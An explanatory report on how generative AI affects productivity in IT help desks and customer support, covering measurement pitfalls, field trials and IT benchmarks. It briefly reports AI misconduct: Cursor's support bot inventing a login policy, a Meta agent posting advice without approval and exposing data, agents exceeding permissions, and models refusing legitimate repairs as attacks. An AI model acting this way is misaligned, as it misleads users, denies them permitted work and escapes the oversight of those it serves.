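# Generative AI in IT support and knowledge work: what it does for productivity, and why executives may overrate the gains

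## What is being measured when AI is said to raise productivity?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other material on request. The kind that matters most at work is the large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write prose. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have bought products built on these models for help desks, for teams that run servers and networks, and for office staff who work mainly in email and documents. Researchers have often found that workers finish particular tasks faster with these tools, but gains for whole companies have been smaller and harder to find. Part of the difficulty is that people use "productivity" to mean several different things.

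The products come in two types. An AI assistant answers questions or drafts text, code or replies for a worker, who decides what to do with the result. Microsoft's M365 Copilot is one: it sits inside Word, Outlook and Teams, where it summarises emails and meetings, drafts documents and looks things up in the company's files. An AI agent carries out a series of steps itself, such as checking who an employee is, unlocking the account and recording the change. (Call centres have long used "agent" for the people who answer customers, and studies of call centres still do.)

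AI use is now common among workers. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that 51.8% of workers in South Korea had used generative AI for their jobs by mid-2025, with the highest rates among professionals, managers and office staff.

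IT support, which most organisations call the help desk or service desk, means the staff and tools that fix employees' or customers' technical problems. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 882,300 computer support specialists in 2024. About 729,500 helped users directly, and the rest looked after networks. The bureau expects the number of user-support jobs to fall by 4% between 2024 and 2034 as organisations bring in chatbots and other automated troubleshooting.

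Help desks organise their work by the ticket, the record of one support request from opening to closing. Tier 1, the first level of support, collects the details, handles routine problems such as forgotten passwords, and passes harder ones to more specialised staff. Under Grand Valley State University's *Service Commitment Goals*, a ticket is "resolved" when the technician has given an answer and "closed" when the person who asked accepts it. The desk reopens the ticket if that person comes back within seven days. Gwinnett County's *Ticketing Standards for the IT Service Desk* forbid technicians to close a ticket merely because they have sent instructions, but require them to close it after three unanswered attempts to reach the person. So even at a strict desk, a count of closed tickets includes some unsolved problems.

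### Five quantities that go by one name

Time per task, which support managers call handle time, is the number of minutes a piece of work takes. It is the easiest quantity to measure and is what people usually mean when they call a tool "20% faster".

The amount of work done is a separate measure, because it depends on how much work there is and how people organise it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) measured customer-support staff by problems solved per hour, which combines the length of each chat, the number of chats a person handles at once and the share of chats that end in a solution.

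Quality needs its own measure, and often more than one. Help desks ask users for ratings and also count reopened tickets, and these can give different results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for chat-support staff at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Customers gave better ratings to staff who had the assistant, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The research organisation METR also distinguishes the speed of work from its value, since a worker may use AI to speed through tasks that were hardly worth doing.

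Economists define labour productivity as output per worker or per hour worked. The usual stand-in is sales per employee, which is convenient because every company knows its sales and headcount. But sales per employee can rise without anyone working faster, for example when a company raises its prices or hands its help desk to a contractor.

Profit is what remains of sales after costs, and the AI tool is itself a cost.

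A gain in one quantity can fail to produce a gain in the next, as in this hypothetical example. A company with 500 employees and $100 million in yearly sales has a help desk of ten technicians, who together close 2,400 tickets a month. It buys each technician an AI assistant for $50 a month.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time per ticket | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Tickets closed per month | 2,400 | 2,400 |
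| Share of tickets reopened | 5% | 5% |
| Yearly sales per employee | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly profit | $5,000,000 | $4,994,000 |

The technicians are 20% quicker, and together they save 240 hours a month. But the number of tickets depends on how often other employees' computers go wrong, so the desk closes no more tickets than before. Since the payroll is also unchanged, profit falls by the price of the licences.

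Faster technicians raise profit only if the company makes use of the 240 hours they save. If a technician leaves and the company does not hire a replacement, it saves about $60,000, the median US wage for this work, which is many times the cost of the assistant. Sales per employee, however, rise only from $200,000 to about $200,400, or 0.2%, which would be too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation. A company can therefore get an excellent return on a help-desk tool without any visible change in its overall productivity.

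### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people, teams or tasks get a tool. The groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) separates laboratory trials, where recruits do a set task under controlled conditions, from field trials in real workplaces. Laboratory trials are better at isolating why a tool helps, but field trials are a better guide to its effects in an office.

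Even a good field trial answers a narrow question. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had 56 companies randomly assign their limited early supply of Copilot licences among more than 6,000 workers. They then tracked for six months how long people spent reading email, sitting in meetings and finishing documents. For privacy reasons they could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not judge its quality. Most workers in the comparison group could still use ChatGPT, so the trial compared Copilot with whatever people were already using rather than with no AI. The Alibaba trial lasted four weeks and covered 5,940 support staff, all with less than a year in the job, so it gives little evidence about experienced staff. Both trials began in 2023 or early 2024, with models several generations behind those on sale at the end of 2026.

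When a company can't assign a tool at random, a staggered rollout is the next best way to measure its effect. The company introduces the tool to different groups at different dates, and researchers use the groups still waiting as the comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,179 support staff at a large American software company in this way. The method measures the effect under ordinary working conditions, often over a longer period than a trial. The order of the rollout can bias the result. If managers start with the teams that are already improving fastest, the estimated gain will include improvement that would have happened anyway. Researchers therefore check whether the groups were on similar trends before the tool arrived. Similar trends make the problem less likely but don't rule it out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that a study of one company can't show what happens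 to employment or wages across an economy.

Surveys of workers can cover much more than a trial of email habits can. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 people, selected and weighted to match the Korean workforce, about their own tasks. They asked how many hours AI had added or removed, and how much each person now produced if output before AI was 100. Asking about time and output separately showed that the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008. But the gains in such a survey are self-reported, so they depend on each person's guess at how work would have gone without the tool.

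Survey results also depend on who answers. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. People who fill in a long questionnaire about AI tools probably like them more than those who don't. METR notes that published surveys have tended to produce larger estimates of the gains than experiments have. It is hard to know how much of the difference is exaggeration, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better.

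Executives can report on the whole company, which workers can rarely see. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effect on jobs, productivity and output. Such surveys include companies where AI has had no effect, which vendors' case studies seldom cover. But an executive who says AI raised productivity by 2% is comparing the company with an imagined version that never bought the tools, and few have measurements to support their answer. Some surveys therefore also ask the same executives about revenue and staffing, and economists use the answers to calculate a second productivity figure.

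Company accounts are the only one of these sources measured in money, and auditors check them. They are also the worst at isolating a cause, because sales and profit respond to prices, demand, interest rates and competitors, and accounts don't record hours saved by AI. The help desk in the example above would not show up in them. Accounts are most useful for checking large claims. If a company announces enormous AI savings but its costs keep growing as before, the savings either went somewhere other than profit or were smaller than announced.

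### Being given a tool and using it

Many people who get an AI tool rarely use it. In an average week of the Copilot trial, 38% of the workers with a licence used it, and the share ranged from 9% at one company to 75% at another. Researchers can therefore estimate the tool's average effect on everyone with a licence or only on those who used it.

The access effect is the average change among everyone who received the tool, including those who ignored it. The use effect is the average change among those who used it. Suppose 100 workers get licences, 40 of them each save half an hour a week, and the other 60 never open the program. The use effect is 30 minutes and the access effect is 12. Dillon and colleagues found nearly the same effects on weekly time spent reading email, which fell by 12 minutes per licence and 31 minutes per regular user.

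Researchers cannot get the use effect by simply comparing users with non-users. People who take up a new tool in its first months may be keener, less busy or more buried in email than their colleagues, and any of these could affect their working time. So researchers begin with the access effect, which the lottery makes trustworthy, and divide it by the share of people whom access turned into users:

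use effect = access effect ÷ share who used the tool because they had access

Dividing the access effect of 12 minutes by the share of people who use the tool, roughly 0.4, gives a use effect of about 30 minutes. Unless everybody uses the tool, the share is below one and the use effect is larger in size than the access effect. The calculation assumes that an unused licence changes nothing. Ni and colleagues checked this at Alibaba by looking separately at staff who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant change in that group's results.

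The effects of access and use also differed widely in the Alibaba trial. Staff used the assistant's suggestions in about 29% of their chats on an average day. Access cut the time they took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%. The use effect, which is the estimated reduction for someone who goes from using the suggestions in no chats to using them in all chats, was 27.6%. Only 6.2% of the staff with access used them that much.

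Reports mix the effect of using AI with the effect of having access to it because the effect of use makes a better headline and readers seldom ask which one is being reported. The Copilot paper's summary gives the half hour saved on email and documents finished 12% faster. Both figures are for users; the document figure per licence was 6%. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) covers a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Its summary leads with the two hours of email a week that users saved, and adds that users were 80% of those with access. The distinction also matters in surveys. In Korea, working time fell by 3.8% among people who had used AI in the previous week and by 1.4% across all workers.

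The access effect is normally the right number for a company deciding whether to buy, because the company pays for every licence, used or not. A manager who buys 100 licences and multiplies by the time saved per actual user will expect to save about 52 hours a week on email, but the trial suggests about 20. The use effect becomes relevant if the company can move idle licences to people who want them, or train more staff to use the tool well. Dillon and colleagues expect the long-run benefit to fall between the two, because more people will take up the tools but later users may gain less than the early enthusiasts did.

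### Who does the measuring

Much of the best evidence comes from people with a stake in the results, because companies that sell AI tools also hold the data on how people use them. All four researchers on the Copilot paper worked at Microsoft, and they thank one of its marketing teams for helping run the trial. Two of the six researchers on the Alibaba paper worked for Alibaba, which built the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are academics, but the firm that sold the AI tool connected them with the software company they studied.

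The sponsor's interest does not make the results wrong. Random assignment works the same way whoever runs it, and the Microsoft team reported plainly that Copilot did not reduce time in meetings. That interest can more easily affect which outcomes are measured, which figure goes into the summary, and which customers take part, since a customer whose rollout failed is unlikely to volunteer.

Academics have no product to sell, but striking results are easier to publish than dull ones, and academics usually need a company's goodwill to get access for their research. Central banks and statistical agencies have the least reason to favour either large or small gains. Suh and Oh are on the staff of the Bank of Korea, which paid for their survey, and central-bank economists worked on *Firm Data on AI*. These institutions study the whole economy, so they seldom ask about specific tasks, such as whether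 a chatbot resolved an IT support request. Consultancies mostly survey managers, and they sell advice on adopting AI. They have reason to report both that the possible gains are large and that most companies are failing to get them, since both findings bring in clients.

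## Why do AI assistants in IT tools give wrong or irrelevant answers?

An AI assistant makes a technician faster only if its answers are right, or at least quick to check. Following one question from the ticket to the technician's screen is the easiest way to see how those answers go wrong.

Suppose an employee writes to the help desk from a hotel, "VPN not working, please help." A VPN (virtual private network) is an encrypted connection that lets a laptop outside the office reach the company's internal systems. The employee moved from sales to finance on Monday, and the transfer removed her account from the group allowed to use the VPN. Neither she nor the help desk knows this yet.

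### From the ticket to the answer

The assistant first turns the ticket into a search query, often adding details from the form, such as the employee's department and laptop model. Tickets rarely contain enough detail for a useful search. Stetson, in *Wednesday IT Therapy*, a newsletter for IT support staff, describes a user who reports that Outlook is broken. The actual problem is slow search, only in shared mailboxes and after lunch, and the user has forgotten to mention being on hotel Wi-Fi abroad. A search for "Outlook broken" will mostly find articles about other problems.

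The next step is retrieval, in which the software finds documents, such as the company's help articles and closed tickets, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Typically, the software has already split these documents into short passages and converted each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the query in the same way and picks the handful of passages that match most closely. But a passage can resemble the query without explaining the problem. For example, users may have complained in hundreds of old tickets that the VPN wasn't working, mostly because of an expired password or a hotel network that blocks VPN traffic.

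The software then assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, the ticket and the retrieved passages. The language model writes its answer a piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Here it would probably suggest that the employee reset her password and reinstall the VPN client, the program on her laptop that makes the connection. That answer is reasonable given the material in the prompt, but it is wrong.

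Finally, the technician decides whether to use the answer. An experienced technician might look at the employee's account first, notice Monday's transfer and fix the problem in two minutes, while a new one may work through the suggested steps in order. When a chatbot deals directly with employees or customers, no technician checks the answer, so the person who asked for help has to judge it.

### Why the answer is wrong

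Outdated documentation is probably the most familiar cause. If a company replaces its VPN server and nobody edits the help article, the assistant will give the old address as confidently as it would the new one. In March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon confirmed that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its own systems had let one user's error spread too far. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written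 code. Amazon disclosed the outdated wiki itself, although it had reason to play down the AI tool's part, so the dispute does not cast doubt on that detail.

Contradictory documentation can also cause wrong answers. One article may tell employees to request VPN access from their manager, while another sends them to an online form. The model can give either instruction or combine them into a procedure that nobody at the company follows.

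Sometimes the assistant uses an article that is correct but describes another version of the product. The steps for version 5 of a VPN client may refer to a menu that version 7 no longer has. The model's training data can also cause this error, because the internet has years of forum posts about old versions and very little about last month's release. Adding the version number to the query helps if the company's record of the laptop is accurate, but Stetson suggests that such records can be years out of date.

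The assistant in the example fails mainly because it has no access to the employee's account. No help article records that she left a permission group on Monday. Without a connection to the company's user directory, the assistant can at best list common causes, including group membership. Nearly all early assistants had this limitation. In January 2024, *Generative AI in ITOps* (Tozzi, 2024) noted that tools like ChatGPT could not connect directly to monitoring systems. Vendors and companies have since built such connections, and an assistant that can look up the account has a good chance of solving this ticket. But someone has to set up each connection and decide how much data the assistant can access, and a security team may reasonably refuse to give it access to the directory.

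Vendors can try to make up for poor search by retrieving more passages, say forty instead of five. This makes the prompt more likely to include the right passage, but it also adds irrelevant ones, such as passages about certificates, hotel networks or a 2022 outage. The assistant may then base its answer on the wrong passages, or mention all of them and leave the technician to sort them out.

The opposite problem arises when retrieval finds nothing useful. Unless the vendor has trained or instructed the model to stop there, it will still produce something that reads like a support reply. This happened to customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, in April 2025. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users were logged out whenever they switched between devices, and some wrote to customer support. "Sam", an AI bot, replied that this was expected behaviour under a new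 login policy. According to eWeek, the email called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". No such policy existed, and the company was looking into a bug. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised on Reddit. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations.

Companies can also be liable for answers their chatbots make up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when chatbots fill gaps with inventions that sound like policy.

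A human check catches many of these errors, but not all. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question from the company's internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, another employee acted on it, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information first reported the incident, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's response. A Meta spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, that a footer marked the reply as automated, and that further checks by the employee who acted on it would have prevented the problem.

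### Correct answers that don't help

Many disappointing answers are correct but tell the technician little that is new. For example, the assistant may suggest confirming that the employee is online, restarting the VPN client and making sure the password is current, all of which the technician has probably already thought of.

A useless answer takes perhaps a minute to read. The ten-person help desk in the earlier example closes 2,400 tickets a month, so a wasted minute on each adds up to 40 hours, a sixth of the 240 hours the assistant saved there. Technicians who keep getting useless answers also stop reading the panel, so they miss the good ones.

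A wrong answer usually does more harm than an irrelevant one, and the harm varies more. Suppose an employee can't connect to the VPN, and the assistant wrongly suggests reinstalling the client. She and the technician each lose half an hour and the VPN still doesn't work, but the lost time shows up in the handle time. It would be worse if the assistant suggested adding her to the network administrators' group, which includes VPN access. The VPN would start working, and the ticket would close quickly and stay closed. But she would also have control over the company's network, and none of the help desk's usual measures would show the problem.

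Companies often judge self-service chatbots by deflection, the number of requests that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. A request can therefore count as a success even if the employee gave up after a useless answer.

### What IT staff report

Stetson's newsletter is a fair sample of how practitioners talk about these tools. Stetson finds AI useful for summarising long tickets, suggesting first checks and spotting that ten complaints about the VPN may share one expired certificate. The main warning is that if a company's knowledge base is wrong, AI will "politely serve wrong answers at scale". Because Stetson knows the work, the newsletter is good evidence of how this failure happens, but it can't show how often, since people rarely write about routine requests that went fine.

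Action1, which sells software for managing employees' computers, polled more than 1,000 system administrators around the world for a July 2026 report. *AI and Automation Fall Short of Sysadmin Expectations* (Muncaster, 2026) compares their answers with forecasts that administrators made in 2024. In those forecasts, 67% expected AI to be detecting and fixing incidents by 2026, but only 19% now report that it does. For troubleshooting, 52% expected to be using AI and 47% are, mainly because administrators use it to suggest explanations, which they then test themselves. AI has come closest to the forecasts in work where a wrong suggestion does little harm until someone acts on it.

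The administrators' leading concern, cited by 74%, was "privacy and accuracy", a category that unhelpfully combines two different worries. According to Action1 (2026), 34% of organisations now require staff to use AI, up from 15% in 2023, while 23% of respondents never use it professionally. In an earlier Action1 survey, covered in Help Net Security's *16% of organizations experience disruptions due to insufficient AI maturity*, more than half of organisations had encountered errors when using AI for troubleshooting, but the models then were much weaker.

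Other surveys of technical staff had similar results. Checkmk, which makes monitoring software, surveyed 262 IT professionals in autumn 2025 and concluded that a lack of trust, including in the accuracy of AI output, was holding back adoption. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reported in October that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic group in a survey on autonomous IT operations.

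The most detailed survey on the consequences of AI mistakes is GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026). GoTo, which sells remote-support and communications software, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 office workers in ten countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Among the IT decision-makers, 25% said that AI mistakes had hurt customers or clients, 23% that they had cost the company money, and 16% that they had seriously disrupted operations. Ninety-one percent worried that AI could make a mistake that harms the company, and 87% said that AI tools often produce output that needs revision.

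These numbers cover every kind of AI tool at work, from free chatbots to software built in-house, not only IT assistants. They also count companies rather than errors, so a leader whose company sent one embarrassing email gives the same answer as one whose company has problems every month. The 25% therefore doesn't measure how often AI is wrong. It could also be too low, because IT leaders only know about the mistakes that reach them. In the same survey, 14% of office workers said they had reported an AI error to a manager and been told to keep quiet about it.

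GoTo's findings on checking are more direct, because people were describing their own habits. More than half of the office workers (55%) said that they don't consistently review AI output even for high-stakes work, and 43% had used output that they suspected was poor or contained errors. People have little reason to invent such admissions. They bear directly on the last step of the VPN example, where everything depends on the technician's check. (The hours that checking takes are a separate matter, which belongs with the question of what happens to saved time.)

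GoTo sells AI tools, and its report recommends better AI tools, along with clearer policies and more training. But none of these vendors gains much from telling customers that AI makes mistakes, so the surveys are reasonable evidence that most IT staff have encountered AI errors. Tests with known answers are better evidence of how often AI gets an IT problem right.

### Tests on real IT problems

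The best-known test is *ITBench*, which IBM researchers introduced in early 2025 (Jha et al., 2025). It tested AI agents on 102 scenarios in site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), security and compliance, and cloud cost control. Agents built on the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios, 25.2% of the security ones and 25.8% of the cost ones. These figures, which people still quote, are for models from nearly two years ago.

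In May 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis and IBM released *ITBench-AA*, a new version for current models. It has 59 incidents, all in systems that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many servers. For each incident the model receives a snapshot of alerts, logs, performance measurements and a map of how the services connect. It searches this material with typed commands for up to 100 turns, then lists the components it identifies as the cause of the failure. In one published example, users cannot reach a shop's website. The alerts show when the trouble began, the logs narrow it to traffic into the site's front end, and the configuration files contain a network rule that blocks every port. The correct answer is the name of that rule. As with the VPN ticket, the cause is a setting that general advice would not identify.

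The scoring is strict. If the model misses any true cause, it gets zero for that attempt. If it names them all, then

score = true causes named ÷ all causes named

If an incident has two true causes, a model that names both, plus one component that was not a cause, scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. A model that names only one of the two causes scores 0. The published result is the average score over 59 incidents, with three attempts at each.

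Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with an average score of 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 46%. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, Claude Opus 4.7 found all the true causes in at least 47% of attempts, and probably in more. A model that found the cause of every single-cause incident but always added one wrong cause would score only 50%, although a technician would find the right cause on every list, so a score of 47% does not mean that a model is wrong more than half the time.

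By late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* at 56.2%, with Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. The top score had risen nine points in six months, with no change in the scoring method.

The test is also relevant to the problem of too much material. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that kept investigating tended to report side effects, or events further up the chain, as causes. This compares different models, so it doesn't prove that Gemini would have done better by stopping sooner. But it fits the experience of technicians who ask about one fault and get a list of six faults.

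Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per incident, while Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, cost $0.14 and scored 37%. A software vendor that includes an assistant in the price of a help-desk tool has good reason to choose a cheaper model, so technicians may be using weaker models than the ones in the headlines.

ITBench-AA tests only diagnosis. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can repair a running system. The researchers introduced faults into three complete business applications, including a workplace chat service and an online shop, and gave the agent an hour and limited permissions to fix each one. A repair had to pass two automatic checks. The first measured whether the application worked normally for three minutes under continuing traffic. The second restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair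 held, and checked that the agent had damaged no data and changed nothing outside its remit. The best of ten agent set-ups passed 64.3% of the time. The failures included wrong diagnoses, half-finished repairs and repairs that broke something else. Occasionally a model refused the task because its safeguards against hacking flagged the repair as an attack, but retrying usually solved this.

The rise from 11.4% to 64.3% is an imprecise measure of progress because the tasks differ. Easier grading is unlikely to explain it, though, because ITBench counted a fault as fixed once its alert cleared, which is an easier check to pass than Incident-Arena's. Incident-Arena has only 20 tasks, and *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a similar test, started with 12, so a few unusual tasks can move a score by several points.

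Fu and colleagues also collect results from related tests that show where agents remain weak. In one, models identified the root cause with an accuracy of 0.76 but backed the diagnosis with the necessary evidence at a rate of only 0.38, so some of the right answers were in effect lucky. In another, the weakest model made up an implausible cause in 40% of its reports, the same kind of failure as in the Cursor case but in a technical setting. In a third, between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid fix. On a test of database repairs, human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of the problems, and the best automated system safely fixed 17.9%.

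These tests all focus more on servers, networks and databases than on the everyday help desk. The closest public tests to the VPN ticket include τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the AI has to guide a simulated customer through a technical fix, and ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) uses ServiceNow's test to check whether agents can finish multi-step office procedures while following company rules.

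### Which failures better models can fix

Better models have clearly reduced reasoning errors. Given accurate logs and enough access, current models find and repair faults that no model could handle in early 2025. They should also be better at noticing that two articles disagree, or that instructions are for an older version of the product, as long as the prompt includes the dates and version numbers. How often models make up information seems to vary a great deal, so the choice of model matters there too.

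The tests are easier than real IT work in one respect, because the logs and measurements in ITBench-AA come directly from the systems and are accurate. A company's help articles are written by busy people who may have since left, so they can be outdated or incomplete. A stronger model cannot fill in missing facts, such as a server address that nobody wrote down. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of research on AI in network and IT operations, argues that a realistic test must include stale or conflicting records, incomplete evidence and limited access to tools, because agents encounter these in practice.

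Live access partly solves this problem, because an agent that can read the current VPN settings doesn't need the article to be right. It doesn't help with facts nobody has written down, such as a rule that finance staff wait a week for remote access. Access also makes mistakes more serious. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given vague instructions did things they weren't allowed to do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. For the employee in the hotel, the sensible arrangement is probably an assistant that can read her group memberships but not change them, with a technician to approve the fix.

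## How much does AI help people who work in IT and customer support?

The evidence is clearest for customer support, where researchers have run large field studies and can measure how long each chat takes and whether the customer comes back. The evidence on IT staff is thinner, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI tools.

### Gains at a software company

The support staff in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study answered technical questions by chat for small American businesses that used the company's software. Most worked in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and staff spent much of that time finding out what was wrong, so the job was closer to an IT help desk than most customer service is. The AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which staff could use or ignore. It ran on GPT-3, and the company introduced it mainly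 between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. (The 14% that people often quote comes from the 2023 draft.) To see where the gain came from, it helps to split the measure in two:

problems solved per hour = chats handled per hour × share of chats solved

Before they had the assistant, staff handled 2.4 chats an hour and solved 82% of them, or 1.97 problems an hour. The assistant let them handle 0.37 more chats an hour. If they still solved 82%, they would solve 2.27 problems an hour, which accounts for the whole 15% gain. The share solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, but that could be chance, and customers' ratings barely changed. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and staff also handled more of them at once.

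Newer and weaker staff got most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked people on their speed, solution rate and customer ratings before the assistant arrived. With the assistant, the bottom fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth solved no more than before. Recruits who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that other recruits took eight to ten months to reach.

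For the top fifth of workers, the share of chats solved and the ratings both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted them, or tempted them to send a ready-made reply when they could have written a better one.

This pattern probably arose because the assistant passed on the habits of good staff. Its vendor had trained the model on the company's old chats, labeled by how each chat ended and whether a top performer had handled it. Top performers tend to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which is slower at first but avoids spending half an hour on the wrong problem. The assistant would show those questions to a new recruit, while top performers already knew them.

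Two findings support this explanation. After the assistant arrived, weaker staff began to word their chats more like stronger staff did. And when the AI software went down, people who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they had probably learned something. The people who followed the suggestions most gained about 25% and those who followed them least gained 10%, but the two groups may have differed in other ways too, so it is harder to say how much following the suggestions helps.

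Over time the top performers also followed more of the AI's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Later versions of the model are trained on their chats, so the assistant could end up learning from its own suggestions. The company has no obvious reason to notice, since these workers still score well on its performance measures.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they seem to have favoured people who were already good at the job. Staff who eventually received it were solving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never did. Comparing each person with their own past record lowers the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. The company also picked 22 people at random for a small pilot before the main rollout. The pilot's gains were about the same size as the main study's, which makes the 15% more believable.

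### Alibaba's faster chats and returning customers

Ni and colleagues' Alibaba trial had the advantage of random assignment throughout. The assistant helped staff identify problems faster, but that step was a small part of a chat averaging nearly eight minutes, and access to the assistant shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. It raised the average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale but did not change the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days, which stayed at 39% among staff who got the assistant.

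Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules. The assistant could help workers explain a refund policy sooner and more politely, but it couldn't grant refunds the policy forbade. The same limit applies to a help desk whose technicians need another team's approval to change an account.

The assistant's effects varied widely between staff. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of staff with the lowest ratings before the trial. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the top fifth, and the share of their customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues compared the top fifth with equally high-rated staff who had no assistant, so the fall can't be explained by the tendency of high ratings to drift back towards the average. However, all the staff had been in the job for less than a year, so even the top fifth were beginners.

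Ni and colleagues think the assistant made top performers worse by disrupting how they handled several chats at once. When these staff used it, they spent about 27% longer away from each chat while they dealt with others, and they replied 9% more slowly. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes, as people do when a chat ends before they have finished. The evidence on time away is statistically weak, but the other explanations look weaker. Top performers used the suggestions in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, so they weren't relying on the tool too heavily. They also didn't seem to get harder problems or less accurate suggestions.

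### Why the verdicts differ

Access to AI had more similar effects at the software company and Alibaba than people usually suggest. Most people cite the software company as proof that AI makes support staff more productive, and Alibaba as proof that it makes customers happier without solving more of their problems.

| | Software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
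| Customer ratings | No clear change | 1.2% higher |
| Whether problems got solved | Share solved up 1.3 points, possibly by chance | Share of customers returning within three days unchanged |
| Top fifth of staff | Slightly lower ratings and share solved | Lower ratings and more returning customers |

Neither company's staff became clearly better at solving problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a large gain because they measure problems solved per hour, which rises when people handle more chats at the same standard. That is a real gain for a company with customers waiting. The software company would probably also have shown little change if it had been judged by repeat contacts, as Alibaba was.

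The work differs too. Technical support involves long diagnoses, where a good suggestion can save several minutes, while most of Alibaba's chats concerned returns, refunds and deliveries under fixed procedures. An IT help desk does both kinds of work, so an assistant should help more with an obscure software fault than with a request for a new laptop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find the largest gains on relatively rare problems.

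Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a third randomised experiment, by Zhang and Narayandas. AI suggestions sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but worked badly when the company had already let the customer down.

### IT administrators

Microsoft has run randomised trials with people who manage employees' accounts and devices. Bono and Xu (2024) hired 181 freelancers for *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* and gave half of them Security Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's sign-in records, device settings and access rules. One task, similar to the VPN ticket, was to work out which access rules had blocked people from signing in on a given day.

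The Copilot group scored 6.97 out of 11 on average and the others 5.18, a gain of about 35%. Copilot users also needed 30% less time to reach the same accuracy. On open-ended questions, they found almost two and a half times as many of the relevant facts. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. A language model graded the open-ended answers by counting how many key facts each contained, so an answer that included the right facts among many irrelevant ones could still get full marks for accuracy. About half the participants had a year or less of experience in managing devices.

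Models have improved a lot since then, and the newer trials test AI agents. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) recruited 162 freelancers, most with more than three years' experience, to work on conditional access policies, which control who can sign in, from where and on what device. The agent suggested changes, and the participants decided what to do with them.

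Participants with the agent were 48% more accurate and took 40 minutes on average, about 35% less than the 62 minutes the others took. Microsoft's headline figure is 43% less time because it holds accuracy constant. Someone who gives up on a hard task finishes quickly, so the researchers estimated how long the unaided group would have needed to match the accuracy of the group with the agent.

The biggest improvement was on the hardest task, finding standard security rules that the company had failed to set up. Administrators without the agent scored 0.15 and those with it scored 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed gaps and false alarms. Even with the agent, a company that relied on these administrators would still have had gaps in its security.

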